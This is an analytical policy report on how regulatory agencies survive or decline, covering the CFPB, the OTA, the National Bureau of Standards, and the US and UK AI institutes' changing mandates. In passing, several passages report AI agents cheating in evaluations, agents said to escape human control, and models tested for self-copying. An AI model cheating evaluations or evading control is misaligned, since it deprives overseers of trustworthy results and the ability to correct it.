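The CFPB opened in July 2011, and in January 2013 it issued a rule requiring lenders to check borrowers' ability to repay almost any home loan. The bureau moved much faster than the Fed had after 1994, although Dodd-Frank required this rule and set a deadline for it. The bureau reports that its enforcement and supervision had secured about $21 billion for consumers by the end of 2024.

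Congress tried to protect the CFPB from the industry's allies by keeping it out of the annual budget process. The director asks the Fed for the money the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Fed must pay. The cap was originally 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two.

The design's weakness is that it depends on the director wanting the money. The law originally let a president dismiss the director only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, told the Fed that the bureau needed no new funds and ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July Congress cut the cap to 6.5%. The administration later argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw money while the Fed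 was operating at a loss. Three judges have ruled against the administration's attempts to halt the funding, most recently in September 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the fullest account of how the bureau shrank. After announcing new priorities, the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has since opened one new case, whereas it used to open between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff fell by 679, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, entirely through retirements and voluntary departures. The bureau also proposed cutting its workforce by 67%.

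The CFPB's leaders say they want to reduce the burden on firms and respect the legal limits on the bureau's authority. They plan to do less where states have "ample authority" to supervise a firm. This could be a sensible way to avoid duplication, but GAO found that the bureau had not defined "ample authority" or identified the firms affected. The bureau also stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states, though these would have been an obvious way to hand over the work.

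Courts have protected the bureau as an organisation better than they have protected its work. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two thirds of the staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In July the bureau and its union agreed to suspend mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Neither the ruling nor the agreement requires managers to open examinations or keeps experienced staff from leaving. An autumn audit found that the departures had made it harder for the bureau to protect its computer systems (Law360, *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*).

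### Narrower bank examinations

American prudential supervisors have also narrowed their work since 2025. The Fed shares prudential supervision with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

Their first change concerned reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity would lose a bank customers or money. In March 2025, the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to stop considering it, and the Fed followed in June. Supporters of the change argued that reputational risk was too vague and that examiners had used it to press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers, such as gun dealers and crypto companies. Critics answered that banks depend on public confidence. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, and the bank failed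 the next morning. But examiners can still consider how easily a bank's depositors might flee, so the change may matter less for safety than critics fear.

More broadly, bank supervisors shifted their focus to "material financial risk", meaning problems that could seriously damage a bank's finances. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal criticism of banks mainly for such problems. The Fed published similar instructions the following month and told examiners not to focus too much on procedures and paperwork. The OCC also dropped some of its fixed examination requirements for small banks.

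Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that examiners had spent too much time on process while the bank's exposure to rising interest rates grew. The Fed's review of the failure, led by her predecessor Michael Barr, found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but acted too slowly. In November 2025, Barr warned that weaker supervision would make it harder to act before losses appear. Bowman's diagnosis has some merit, but poor management often shows up before financial damage does, so a strict test of material harm could delay action when problems are easiest to fix.

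The staff cuts weaken the claim that the agencies only want better focus. The Fed planned to reduce its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. In 2025, the FDIC announced cuts of about a fifth of its workforce. If the aim were only to move attention from paperwork to serious risks, the agencies could have reassigned these people. Supporters can reply that narrower work needs fewer staff. Large bank failures are rare, so it may take years to tell who was right.

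### What separation achieved and what it cost

Splitting the mandates made one agency clearly responsible for work that had been neglected. The CFPB does not set interest rates, so it could not put off mortgage rules to work on them, and the PRA does not have to divide its time between bank capital and funeral plans. A split also makes neglect easier to see. The Fed left its mortgage power largely unused for 14 years, and this drew fairly little public attention, whereas GAO could document the CFPB's retreat within two years by counting examinations and cases.

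The split gave the FCA a clearer focus, but Parliament weakened it by adding new aims and so many new firms that the FCA now regulates a wider range of firms, in some respects, than the FSA did. A legislature that splits an agency therefore needs a way to limit what it adds later, such as requiring ministers to say which existing duty should get less attention.

Splitting also created boundaries that officials have to manage. The British regulators have written agreements on sharing information, and in November 2026 they reported that their agreement on payments was working well. That is their own assessment, however, and the government's plan to merge the Payment Systems Regulator suggests ministers still find the arrangement too costly for firms. But single regulators also leave gaps because no agency covers everything, as happened with the FSA and the Bank of England before 2008.

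The political damage was greatest in the United States. The CFPB has one purpose, and many of the firms it regulates oppose it, so politicians can attack it without disrupting a service those firms want. Its collapse has also become a partisan issue. A press release from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026), presented GAO's findings as proof of an "assault" on the bureau. The FCA has also faced years of complaints that it is too cautious, but firms need its authorisation to do business, and ministers have responded by changing its duties instead of trying to dismantle it.

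Consumer protection might have been safer in a broader agency, though the evidence for this is limited. The Fed's supervisory staff also shrank in the same period, but the cuts were much smaller than those the administration planned for the CFPB. The Fed also has more independence from the president and does work that banks value. But consumer protection had been safe inside the Fed before 2010 partly because the Fed did so little of it.

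## How small technical bodies survive or die

An agency's organisation can outlast its capacity, as at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and its function can outlast both.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) recounts that Republicans had promised to close three science agencies at the US Department of the Interior. In 1995 Congress abolished one of them, the Bureau of Mines, along with most of its functions, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. Congress also ended the National Biological Service as a separate body, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived intact.

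Mass job losses like those at the Bureau of Mines seem to be unusual. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober, 2020) used about 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow the staff of agencies that Congress closed after accusing them of serving special interests. In most cases they were no more likely than similar employees to leave government, and their pay did not suffer. Some gained, such as the staff of the Commodity Exchange Authority, a much-criticised office in the Department of Agriculture, whom Congress moved into a new and more powerful commission in 1974. But salary is an imperfect measure of capacity, because specialists who move to unrelated offices keep their salaries without using their expertise.

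### How often agencies end

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first systematic count of agency deaths in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 US federal agencies he listed as existing in 1923, only 27, about 15%, had ceased to exist by 1973, or roughly one death a year for every 300 agencies.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that about half had gone within 12 years. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the main executive departments, many of which performed core functions of the state.

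Lewis instead took 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and followed each from its start. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in a typical year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

Part of this gap comes from how studies define the end of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it had changed its name, location and functions, even if many of its staff continued some of the same work. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) shows how much such choices matter. One British study, which treated a change in an agency's governance structure as its end, counted 109 deaths among 153 agencies in 23 years. The higher rates are therefore good evidence that governments often reorganise agencies, but weaker evidence that governments stop doing the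 agencies' work.

The American figures are also limited because Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and most research institutions, the agencies most like AI institutes. He did include the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

### What raises the risk

Lewis estimated how different conditions change an agency's hazard, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. In his model, the hazard at age *t* is

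*h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)*,

where *h₀(t)* is a baseline that depends only on age, *x* is a characteristic of the agency or its circumstances, and *β* measures that characteristic's effect. For agencies that Congress created by statute, *β* was about −0.7, so their hazard was about half that of agencies created by executive action. If one group of agencies faces a 4% risk each year and another faces 2%, about 66% of the first group and 82% of the second will last ten years.

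The benefit of a statute may be smaller than this suggests. Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has broad support, and that support would help protect the agency anyway.

An agency's risk of closure at any given time was about 67% higher when the president's party was not the one that held the presidency at the agency's creation. The risk was more than three times as high when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Performance may matter less than politicians' wish to make their mark. British executive agencies that missed official targets were not at higher risk of closure, but ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

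The evidence on independence is mixed. The 27 Roosevelt-era organisations outside any existing agency lasted 36 years on average, compared with 23 years for the 36 inside one. But Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design features like this changed as organisations aged. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) points to a possible drawback of independence. If the agencies that presidents control least are also the ones that last, presidents will find it harder to manage the government.

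The effect of age on an agency's survival is less obvious. The traditional view, from the economist Anthony Downs, was that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and grows safer as it gains allies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes instead that the risk of closure starts low, rises as failures come to light, and then falls for agencies that have proved themselves. Politicians wait at first because they learn about an agency mostly from its occasional failures, and because closing it is costly and hard to undo.

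The records of 398 agencies supported this account. An agency's risk of being closed was low in the first year and peaked between the fifth and twelfth years, depending on the statistical model. Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis argue that this is because closing an agency costs money in the short term and another office often has to take over its duties.

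### Nobody has measured breadth directly

None of these studies measured how many subjects, goals, functions or clients an agency had. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) comes closest. It followed 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, using each agency's annual entry in an official government manual to count the purposes it had added or dropped since the year before. Neither adding nor dropping purposes had a statistically significant effect on survival. This is only indirect evidence about breadth, because an agency that goes from two purposes to three counts the same as one that goes from 20 to 21.

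Timing had a much larger effect. Agencies that changed their stated purposes a year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to end. Those that waited until after the law did better, although this was clear only for changes made two years later. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency should let legislators move first. The result may be a warning against mission creep, or the cause may run the other way. Managers who know that Congress is unhappy with their agency may rewrite its mission to try to save it. The early changes were also rare, appearing in about 1% of the yearly records.

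Small agencies were about three times as likely to end as larger ones, and agencies with a built-in expiry date were almost three times as likely to end as those without one. Both results matter for technical bodies, which tend to have small budgets.

### The National Bureau of Standards and a battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, founded in 1901, was the American government's measurement laboratory and had many clients. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), it helped write voluntary industrial standards and tested materials for government purchases, and by 1930 investigations for other agencies made up 54% of its budget.

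In the late 1940s a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder he said would extend the life of car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had tested battery additives for decades and found them useless. *Time* reported that the bureau tested AD-X2 three times and reached the same conclusion each time. The bureau's work became a political problem because a business group publicised its general findings on additives and the Post Office relied on it to accuse Ritchie's company of fraud. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the bureau's official history, compares the affair with another product dispute and finds that both arose from results the general public could read.

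Ritchie complained to Congress, and senators on the small business committee took up his case. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran separate tests, and the committee's adviser interpreted their results as favourable to AD-X2. Ritchie also had satisfied customers, but their reports were poor evidence because a weak battery may recover after a slow recharge with or without an added powder. The bureau therefore compared treated batteries with untreated ones.

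Republicans took over the presidency and Congress in January 1953. Within weeks the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, saying that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective". History Today's *AD-X2* describes how employees arriving for work on 3 April found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions. Scientists across the country protested, and many of the bureau's staff threatened to resign. Weeks soon let Astin stay temporarily. On 1 May, Astin defended the bureau's work before about 500 physicists at a meeting of the American Physical Society (APS 2024). In August, Weeks announced he would keep Astin permanently and called him "a member of my team", Time reported.

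Weeks had meanwhile asked for two outside reviews. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that the bureau's battery tests were sound and that AD-X2 had no merit. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories, reviewed the bureau as a whole. It found that military projects had come to dominate while basic measurement research was underfunded, and it recommended moving the weapons work to the Defense Department.

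The government transferred that work and roughly 2,000 staff to the Army and the Navy in September 1953. This was a huge cut, but it meets the tests for a genuine return to focus better than the EPA and CDC cases do. Weapons work was far from the bureau's original purpose, the Army and the Navy continued it and kept the specialists, and funding for measurement research grew later in the decade. The transfer also had little to do with batteries, so Ritchie's allies gained nothing from it.

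The bureau kept its director and its methods, but it could not make other agencies act on its results. The Post Office dropped its case, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint about Ritchie's advertising. The bureau later became NIST, the parent body of the US AI institute.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to help it identify the benefits and dangers of new technology early. Members worried that they depended too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Congressional committees requested most of its studies.

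By the early 1990s the office had about 200 staff and an annual budget of about $22 million. It produced around 750 studies in total, on subjects from acid rain to nuclear weapons. Staff consulted panels of outside experts and interest groups, and usually set out several policy options without recommending one. This helped the office avoid taking sides but slowed its reports. A major study often took 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have voted.

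Some Republicans distrusted the office from the start because Senator Edward Kennedy, a prominent Democrat, had been one of its main sponsors. Its work on missile defence deepened their distrust. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that President Reagan's hope of a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote to guide policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked other experts to review it, and they supported Carter.

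Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. They argued that universities, the National Academies and other congressional offices could provide the same advice as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an effort to save a smaller version of the OTA, but the final spending law paid only for shutting it down. The office closed in September 1995.

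Carpenter and Lewis add that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects they thought lay outside its original charter, such as health care, and that the Democratic majority had been willing to overlook this expansion. The complaint about mission creep is only partly fair, because congressional committees had requested much of this work. But a request from one party's committee chairs does not bind the other party, and the new majority had no reason to see the health studies as its own.

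Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, so it could restart the office by funding it. The House rejected small restart budgets in 2014 and 2018, and in 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million, but the final law left it out. GAO has partly taken over the function. It carried out a trial technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The office's old reports are still available online, but the staff who wrote them had dispersed long before then, so GAO had to rebuild much of the capacity.

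### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

Congress set up the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989 to study which medical treatments work and to sponsor guidelines for doctors. It did not regulate, and doctors could ignore its advice. But insurers could cite a federal guideline to refuse payment.

In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute back pain, written by a 23-member panel under the orthopaedic surgeon Stanley Bigos. The panel concluded that most patients recover within about a month and that few need surgery. A separate team, funded by the agency and led by the physician Richard Deyo, had already found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

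Many back surgeons objected. Their professional association, the North American Spine Society, criticised the research methods, and one of its board members founded a group that lobbied Congress to close the agency. A maker of spinal screws sued to block the guideline and lost. The surgeons had a reasonable point that a lack of good trials does not prove an operation fails. But that was an argument for better trials, and closing the agency would have removed a likely source of funding for those trials.

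The campaign succeeded as far as it did because the agency had other enemies. Its staff had helped with President Clinton's failed health reform, and the new Republican majority was looking for programmes to cut. In 1995 the House proposed eliminating the agency in its budget plan. Other medical organisations defended it, and Congress kept it but cut its budget by more than a fifth.

In 1996, after sponsoring 19 guidelines, the agency's leaders ended this work, which had caused the most trouble. They began paying universities and research organisations to review the evidence on particular treatments, and medical societies and insurers could use these reviews to write their own guidelines. In 1999 Congress renamed the body the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, removing "policy" from its title, and within a few years its budget was well above the 1995 level.

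This was a sensible bargain if the reviews influenced doctors as much as the guidelines had. But it gave medical societies more say over advice on operations their members earn money from. Even after the compromise, House Republicans proposed to abolish the agency again in 2012 and 2015.

In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy. That spring the agency lost a large share of its roughly 300 employees to layoffs and departures. This happened without any change to the 1999 law, which therefore did little to protect the agency's capacity.

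### Law, enemies and friends

| | National Bureau of Standards | Office of Technology Assessment | Agency for Health Care Policy and Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom its findings hurt | A small manufacturer with allies in the Senate | No single industry, though supporters of missile defence objected | Back surgeons and makers of surgical screws |
| Who relied on it | Industry, scientists, the military and other agencies | Congress | Health researchers, some doctors and insurers |
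| Organisation | Survived | Closed in 1995 | Survived under a new name |
| Function | Kept measurement and testing, lost weapons work | Partly revived at GAO | Kept research, gave up guidelines |
| Capacity | Kept its measurement scientists | Staff dispersed | Recovered after 1995, fell sharply in 2025 |

Congress had created all three bodies by statute, so weak legal footing cannot explain why they fared differently. Those statutes did not guarantee funding, and the two crises of 1995 were fights over annual budgets. Lewis's finding on statutes is compatible with this, because a statute lowered the risk of closure without removing it.

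Findings that hurt an organised group caused trouble for the bureau and the health agency. Yet both survived, while the OTA closed although it had no enemy as determined as the surgeons. The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, is better evidence that such enemies can close an agency. According to Libgober, it let large contractors off lightly for years. Congress let its authorisation lapse in 1976, after reformers had exposed its failings and industry lobbyists had turned against it. The board's new leaders then recovered more money, but Congress cut off its funding in 1979. Its opponents also had a respectable argument, since the Pentagon by then employed thousands of auditors to check contracts in advance.

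Differences in constituency fit the three cases best. The OTA covered a very wide range of subjects, but its only client was Congress. Once the leadership of Congress changed, hardly anyone outside it stood to lose a service they needed. The bureau had a wide clientele, including scientists and manufacturers who could not easily get national measurement standards elsewhere. The health agency was between the two. A wide clientele therefore seems to have protected these bodies more than a wide range of subjects did, although three cases with known outcomes can only suggest this. Astin also benefited because other scientists could check a battery test and say publicly who was right. It was much harder to settle whether a balanced report on energy policy was worth an 18-month wait.

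## How the mandates of the US and UK AI institutes have changed since 2023

The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023 and housed it within NIST, the successor to Allen Astin's bureau. The institute's first tasks included developing standards for testing AI models and for identifying AI-generated content. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It signed its first voluntary agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

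The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. It was founded to test advanced models, do safety research and share information with other governments and the public. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put safety and security within the institute's scope, and the planned tests also covered biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy.

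Ministers and presidents have since changed both remits without passing any legislation.

| Change | Subjects | Goals | Functions | Clientele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, 2025 | Narrower: individual rights dropped | Wider: competition with adversaries and resistance to foreign regulation added | Wider: representing American interests abroad | Wider: adversaries' models added |
| US institute, 2026 | Same on paper | Same on paper | Narrower: public reports stopped, and other agencies lead a new testing system | Wider: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access |
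| UK institute, 2025 | Mixed: bias dropped, criminal misuse added | Little change | Little change | Slightly wider: firmer instructions to test models from anywhere |
| UK institute, 2026 | Little change | Little change | Wider: more work on standards and advice to the prime minister | Little change |

### Fewer harms, more purposes

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. The new description of its work left out individual rights and introduced a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

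The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that tests can already reveal. Evaluators can check today whether a model will help someone write malicious software, but it is much harder to show in advance that a model might escape its developers' control. The institute can still study other dangers, because the three named are only examples, and its staff have published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. But managers with a small budget will probably put the named dangers first. According to ABC News, the public was growing anxious by November 2026 about reports of AI agents that had escaped human control, a danger that the institute's official description does not mention.

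The US institute gained new purposes even as its list of harms shrank. Its work on adversaries' models, its duty to resist foreign regulation and its aim of securing American "dominance" of international standards were all new. Testing a Chinese model uses many of the same methods as testing an American one, so these two jobs are complements in the multitask model. Arguing against foreign regulation requires different skills, and it conflicts with the institute's testing because officials who tell other governments that American models need no further rules have a reason to hope that their colleagues find nothing alarming in those models.

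Congress did not provide more money for the extra work. It allowed the institute up to $10 million in both 2024 and 2026.

The second renaming mattered much less. After President Trump's September 2026 order on terminology, the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, the term "super intelligence" better captures the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". NIST lists essentially the same tasks for the institute as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

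### The White House moves closer

More important changes took place in 2026 without any new statement of the remit. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this from a report by the news site The Information. In April, the administration hired a new director for the institute and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the institute's acting director.

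Trump's June order on advanced AI gave other agencies the lead on a new system for testing the most capable models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the voluntary early-access programme and a classified process for identifying these models. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the aim as an "early look" at powerful models, particularly their cyber capabilities.

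The order put other agencies in charge of government testing for cyber risks, the first of the institute's three named dangers. It did not formally take anything from the institute, whose remit covers only unclassified evaluations. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thought the new system might build on the institute's existing evaluations, because much of the government's technical expertise was there. If so, the institute could do much of the testing while other agencies decide what to test and who sees the results.

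The institute also stopped publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published on 10 June, relayed an American newspaper's account that the administration had told the institute to end them. The halt may not have been immediate or complete, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released six days later, on 16 June. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

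An agency may have good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But it can withhold dangerous details and still publish its main conclusions. If the institute reports only on Chinese models, its published work will help American companies compete, but Americans will learn little from it about the models they mostly use.

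In October, Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press published its account of informal reporting to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told AP she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think access to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. An agency close to the president may both gain resources and lose the freedom to publish findings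 that embarrass him.

So far, more evidence supports the critics' concern. The reports stopped after the White House officials were reportedly invited to help run the institute, though this does not prove that either of them ordered the halt. The hoped-for money has not arrived. Outside scientists cannot defend the institute's results, as they defended the bureau's in the AD-X2 affair, if they never see them. The White House cyber office also declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit group, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

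OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is not good evidence of capture, because a company may want a competent tester for other reasons. Good results would reassure its customers, or it may prefer one federal tester to many state ones. It would be more worrying if the company also had a say in which results the institute published.

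### Britain drops "safety"

British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), he stressed that its staff were scientists and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) set out the changes in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The letter gave fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of crimes that AI could enable.

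Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding document had already included open-source systems, so this was less of a change than it may sound. He warned in the letter that future risks might come "from the models themselves", so the remit still covered research into loss of control as well as human misuse. The AI Security Institute accordingly lists risks from autonomous systems among its research priorities, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

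The government played down the change. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was broadly true of the institute's work, which had centred on dangerous capabilities from the start, but less true of its written mandate, because the founding document had specifically listed bias and discrimination as subjects for testing.

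Moving work on bias elsewhere could sensibly focus the institute if another body took it over. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and to his department's work on AI assurance, services that check whether AI systems are reliable and safe. But these programmes did not fully replace what the institute could have done, because its staff could examine some leading models before release, while grant-funded researchers usually have to wait until a model is on sale.

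The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected instead to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI despite the models' security flaws. An institute that promoted military use of the models it tests would have conflicting goals, but Kyle's letter describes the partnership as a way to assess models' scientific capabilities, which is ordinary work for an evaluator.

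### The Alan Turing Institute

Ministers put much blunter pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, a charity founded by a group of universities in 2015 that became Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It researched subjects including health, the environment and defence. In July 2025 Kyle urged its chair to make defence and national security the core of its work and to change its leadership, and he indicated that the government might review its long-term funding. The next month, staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. Its chief executive announced her resignation in September, and the institute closed or wound down many projects that no longer fitted its priorities. Kyle could not rewrite an independent charity's purposes, but the charity depended on a government grant of about £100 million over five years. There was a case for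 focus, since critics had long complained that the institute spread itself over too many small projects, and universities could continue some of its health and environmental research. But threatening the whole grant also made jobs less secure for the defence researchers whom ministers wanted to keep, and Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that such insecurity discourages people from building expertise.

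### No statute and no guaranteed access

The UK institute has no legal identity apart from the government. It began as a directorate, or internal division, of the science and technology department and has since moved to the Cabinet Office. On 30 November 2026 its website still described it as part of its former department.

Ministers have repeatedly avoided committing to give the UK's AI Security Institute its own powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and in October a peer asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions. Both times ministers answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, which an employment or health regulator can examine. It works less well for a general model that could help with cyberattacks in any industry,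 because no single regulator is clearly responsible for it.

The campaign group ControlAI says the UK government had already promised to make the institute a statutory body. ControlAI also wants a regulator that would license developers of advanced AI and prohibit dangerous capabilities. These proposals are separate, because Parliament could make the institute statutory, as a House bill would do for its American counterpart, and still leave it as an evaluator. A licensing power would change the institute's main function and require staff who can write rules, gather legal evidence and defend decisions in court.

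Without a statute, the institute's access to models has varied. In 2024 MPs on the science committee found that it could not test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to allow this at the government's AI summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's statement to MPs (Hansard, *AI Safety*, 2025). The count shows that access had improved, but not how many of the tests took place before release, how long they lasted or whether developers changed anything as a result.

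The 17-day interruption in September 2026 followed the White House's reported request to the companies and was unrelated to British policy. The institute's written mandate did not change during that time. A delay that long can matter a great deal to evaluators because a company may release a model within weeks of finishing it, which leaves late testers less chance of getting faults fixed before release.

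The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this access "really, really unique" and told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before release if that became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But a British law could not easily stop an American president from asking American companies to wait.

### From testing to advising

The UK institute has also become more involved in advising the government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser for a time. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would step back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances and become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

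In the same announcement, Narayan praised Leung for building up the institute, for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain. The institute therefore had a senior leader whose other job included promoting AI investment. This gave its scientific findings a direct route to the prime minister, but it also meant that one person faced some of the conflict between promotion and safety, even though the institute's own mandate did not include promotion.

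In October ministers gave the institute a larger part in technical standards. The minister said at Imperial College London that it would take a "significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The government planned to publish an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon. This work is close to testing, since designing a good test for cyber capabilities already involves much of the work of writing a standard for such tests.

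Narayan compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a better argument for stronger powers than a description of the institute, because factory inspectors could enter mills and enforce the law, whereas the institute's staff need a company's permission to examine a model.

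The AI Security Institute's most prominent advice so far came in a four-page letter from its directors dated 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day, and his office published the letter that afternoon. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham at the hearing, later posted the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

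The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, possibly with serious consequences.

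Burnham responded with four principles for international discussion: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and a commitment to using AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, but did not say which body would supply them or whether companies would have to accept them. If the institute supplied them, its work would be more like a bank supervisor's than a test laboratory's.

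The warning was well within the AI Security Institute's expertise, as its trends report of December 2025 had already covered tests of whether models could speed up AI research or copy themselves to other computers. The new step was for its directors to send a general judgement about the direction of AI straight to the head of government. The letter's publication contrasts sharply with the American halt on reports. But it is only a mild test of independence, because the letter supported Burnham's existing plan to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. A finding that undermined a government policy would be a harder test.

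### Complaints from Parliament

Some MPs think the institute has paid more attention to ministers than to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, that his organisation had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be unavailable. The committee wanted the meeting for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work.

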